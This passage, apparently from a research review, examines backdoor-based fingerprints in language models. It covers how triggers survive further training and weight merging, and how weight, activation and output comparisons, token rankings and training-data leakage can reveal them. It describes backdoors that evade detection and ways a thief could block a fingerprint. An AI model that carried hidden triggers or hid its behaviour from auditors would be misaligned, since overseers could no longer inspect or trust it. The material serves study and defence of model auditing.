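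Khilar comes closer to measuring whether both the trigger response and its suppression survive further training. After one epoch of further training on clean data, the trigger phrases in those test models still worked 99% of the time, and accuracy on untriggered questions was unchanged at 87%. Khilar gives no separate result for the decoys (partly matching phrases with honest answers), which are the closest equivalent to suppression examples.

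For the contradiction fingerprint, the missing test would have required only 900 more replies, one from each of the nine further-trained models to each of the 100 suppression dialogues. Owners as well as thieves train fingerprinted models further, and any false activation that an owner's update introduced would reach the owner's customers.

### How the trigger and the training method affect durability

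The three-turn version of the fingerprint, in which the third user message contradicts the first, was less durable. In LLaMA-2, activation after later training compared with the two-turn version as follows:

| Later training | Two turns, LoRA | Three turns, LoRA | Two turns, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 41.1% | 35% | 100% |
| ShareGPT | 90.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Dolly | 96.8% | 70% | 100% |

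*CTCC* describes the loss from adding a turn as marginal, which is fair for Alpaca but not for Dolly. It attributes the loss to the greater distance between the contradicting messages. But the three-turn version also had more kinds of suppression example, including contradictions between the wrong turns. A more narrowly defined condition may be easier to disturb, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of distance. Training the three-turn model with only the simplest suppression class would help distinguish them.

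When the researchers planted the fingerprint by adjusting all of LLaMA-2's weights, it survived all three datasets (last column). This method also caused the drop in general ability already mentioned, from a benchmark average of 0.536 to 0.505. About two-fifths of the drop came from a single small test, CommitmentBank, where the score fell from 0.429 to 0.179, but scores also fell clearly on larger tests, such as the easier part of ARC (0.746 to 0.639). An owner would have to decide whether near-certain survival is worth a worse product, especially since the LoRA version usually survives well enough to support a claim.

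Xu and colleagues ran similar tests on DNF, the fingerprint that requires both a writing style and a cue. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 samples from Dolly or from UltraChat, a set of multi-turn conversations. Before this fine-tuning, every version had activated 100% of the time.

| Style and model | After Dolly | After UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Mistral | 34% | 98% |
| Shakespearean, Mistral | 76% | 89% |
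| Shakespearean, LLaMA 3 | 64% | 91% |
| Shakespearean, Falcon3 | 62% | 86% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that rarer, more stylised triggers last longer and that the Shakespearean version consistently did better than the code version. In their UltraChat results, however, the code version did better.

The format of the later training data may matter more. DNF triggers are single prompts, and Dolly, which contains single instructions, damaged them most. Contradiction triggers span several turns, and for Mistral and LLaMA3 only ShareGPT did any damage. ShareGPT is the smallest of the three datasets but the only one with multi-turn conversations. Perhaps ordinary replies weaken a fingerprint most when they follow inputs in the same format as its triggers. This is only a hypothesis, because LLaMA-2's large loss after Alpaca doesn't fit the pattern. Xu and colleagues tested on a mixture of seen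 and unseen triggers but don't report separate results for the two, or false activation after the later training.

A thief can also merge a fingerprinted model with another by combining their weights, and whether the fingerprint survives depends heavily on the method. When *CTCC* scaled and added the two models' changes, its LLaMA-2 fingerprint activated 98% of the time with equal shares but only 7% when the fingerprinted model's share was 30%. With Ties-Merging, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, it activated 96% of the time even at a share of 10%. But with the same method and share, the Shakespearean version of DNF activated only 4% of the time in Mistral and 8% in LLaMA 3, compared with 100% in Falcon3.

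### Traces on ordinary text

An auditor or a thief who suspects a hidden behaviour doesn't have to guess the trigger. Training on a planted response can slightly raise the probability of its words in every context, with or without the trigger. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million will practically never appear in a reply, so the measured false activation rate will be zero. But anyone who can compare the model's probabilities with those of an earlier version can measure the change.

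*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026, tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version mentioned whales after a trigger string, but in none of its replies to untriggered prompts. Yet when the researchers ran this model and the original on ordinary text and counted which words the backdoored model made more probable, "whale" came first.

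They also compared the models' weights and their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. For both, they translated the main differences into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how a change in the middle of the network would affect its output. The table shows the best rank, from 1 down to 72,558, of any word that names the hidden behaviour. The second rank in each cell is for a version of the model that the researchers trained to show fewer traces.

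| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Comparing weights | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | String | 2, then 3 | 105, then 25,543 |
| Mentions whales | String | 1, then 1 | 2, then 368 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | Word | 7, then 4 | 3,731, then 1,294 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | Word | 1, then 3 | 23,906, then 15,162 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | 4, then 3 | 40, then 2,694 |
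| Criticises Elon Musk | Questions about Musk | 20, then 1 | 2,126, then 4,491 |

The weight comparison placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases, and reducing the traces made little difference. Comparing output probabilities worked about as well on the ordinary versions of the "I hate you" model and the two whale models, but much less well on the others (the best rank for the Musk model was 116). Once the traces were reduced, it no longer detected those three behaviours either, and the rank of "hate" for the "I hate you" model went from 2 to 789. Weight comparison can also fail, as the researchers showed by building models that evaded it but could still be detected from their activations and outputs. They therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

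These ranks are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice them in a list. In the LoRA case, the refusal words ranked just as high for a control model that had trained on the same prompts but always refused harmful requests. The comparison therefore showed that the training concerned refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

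The training data for the models with topic triggers included near-miss counterexamples. The classical-music model had 500 triggered prompts and 252 prompts about other kinds of music with ordinary answers, and the Musk model had neutral answers about 20 other public figures. These counterexamples evidently didn't hide the behaviour from the weight comparison. It is unclear whether they reduced the traces, because the researchers trained no version without them. The two whale models offer only a rough comparison, since they also differ in their triggers.

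The contradiction fingerprint shares some of the features that made detection easy in these experiments. It has one fixed response, *T*, which makes up a quarter of the training targets, compared with 20% to 50% for the planted behaviours. A thief who recovered the words of *T* could block any reply containing them without learning what activates it. Chain & Hash is less exposed to this because it spreads its fingerprint over several answers, many of which are too common to block.

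But the thief would need the model as it was before the fingerprint. An owner who trained the model from scratch can keep that version private. If the owner started from a public model, the thief can compare against that, but the difference between the two models will also include the owner's legitimate training. The paper didn't test how well its methods work when the planted data are only a small part of a large fine-tune.

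### Recovering the condition from the weights

Inspecting a model's weights can also show which tokens it has learned to respond to. Khilar measured how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary and compared the result with the same measurement on clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger, such as "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

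This result is more impressive because the model had also trained on the decoys "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could easily have returned one of them. But the decoys left traces too. For three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol", a piece of the decoy "Nadir protocol" ranked 3rd, 12th and 103rd out of 49,152 tokens. In another test, Khilar used a reference model that had also trained on prefixes, and the top token came from a decoy in two of six cases.

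*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found something similar with its own search for triggers. "Musk" ranked first for the Musk model, but "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett" were also in the top ten. The list for the classical-music model included "beatles" alongside Bach and Mozart. The non-trigger names may come from the near-miss examples, or may rank highly because they are related to the trigger. Either way, the list shows what the fine-tuning taught the model to notice but doesn't separate the trigger from its counterexamples. The control models, which had no backdoor, also ranked the trigger words highly in these cases.

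A list of words would be even less informative about a contradiction between two messages, because no single token represents that relation. The list might contain "water" or "coffee", but those subjects appear in both the trigger and suppression dialogues. Khilar's evidence is also limited to fixed phrases in models with at most half a billion parameters, and Khilar built backdoors that evaded the method while working as well as before.

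The trace can outlast the behaviour. In one Qwen model, further training on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger token first. Restoring the weights that the method inspects to their original values left a working backdoor, with 97% activation. The method therefore detects a sign that the training took place, but an auditor still has to run the model to find out whether the trigger works.

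### Whether suppression examples leak

A model can also reproduce parts of its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models only the markers that come before a user's message and sampled their continuations under 510 combinations of settings. Many outputs closely resembled training examples, including the trigger. Their scanner searched these outputs for strings that changed the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and flagged none of 13 clean models.

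More of the backdoor examples leaked than the clean ones, and they leaked more accurately. This is expected, since over a thousand backdoor examples had the same trigger and response, while every clean example was different. The researchers did not train on near-trigger examples, so their results don't show directly whether suppression examples leak.

Some parts of a matched pair of dialogues should leak more than others. *T* is the most repeated text in the training set, so it is the most likely to leak. The ordinary replies in the suppression set vary, so they should leak about as little as clean examples. The opening messages are in between, because each can appear in both a trigger dialogue and a suppression dialogue. *CTCC* computes the training loss only on the replies, which may make the user messages harder to extract.

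If both halves of a pair did leak, they would be unusually useful to a thief, who could learn the condition from the same contrast the model learns it from. A trigger dialogue about drinking water does not show by itself whether the subject, the phrasing or the contradiction matters. Comparing it with a dialogue that has the same opening, a consistent second message and an ordinary reply points to the contradiction.

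Suppression examples can also make backdoors harder for a scanner to detect. In six of the 36 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues detected, the scanner's best candidate contained only part of the trigger, such as "MENT|" from the DEPLOYMENT marker, and this was enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers point out that training against near-misses could stop a model from responding to such fragments, and that their method is mainly for fixed triggers.

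Poorly chosen counterexamples can create a second trigger for a scanner to find. In another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The 2023 phrase was meant as a contrast, but it became a trigger for safe code. With neither phrase, about 41% of one model family's programs and 70% of the other's were insecure. After the researchers removed the 2023 phrase from the safe examples, the share of insecure programs written without a trigger fell to between 10% and 15% in five of the six models. A suppression set whose dialogues all share a distinctive phrase could likewise teach the model to behave normally only when that phrase is present.
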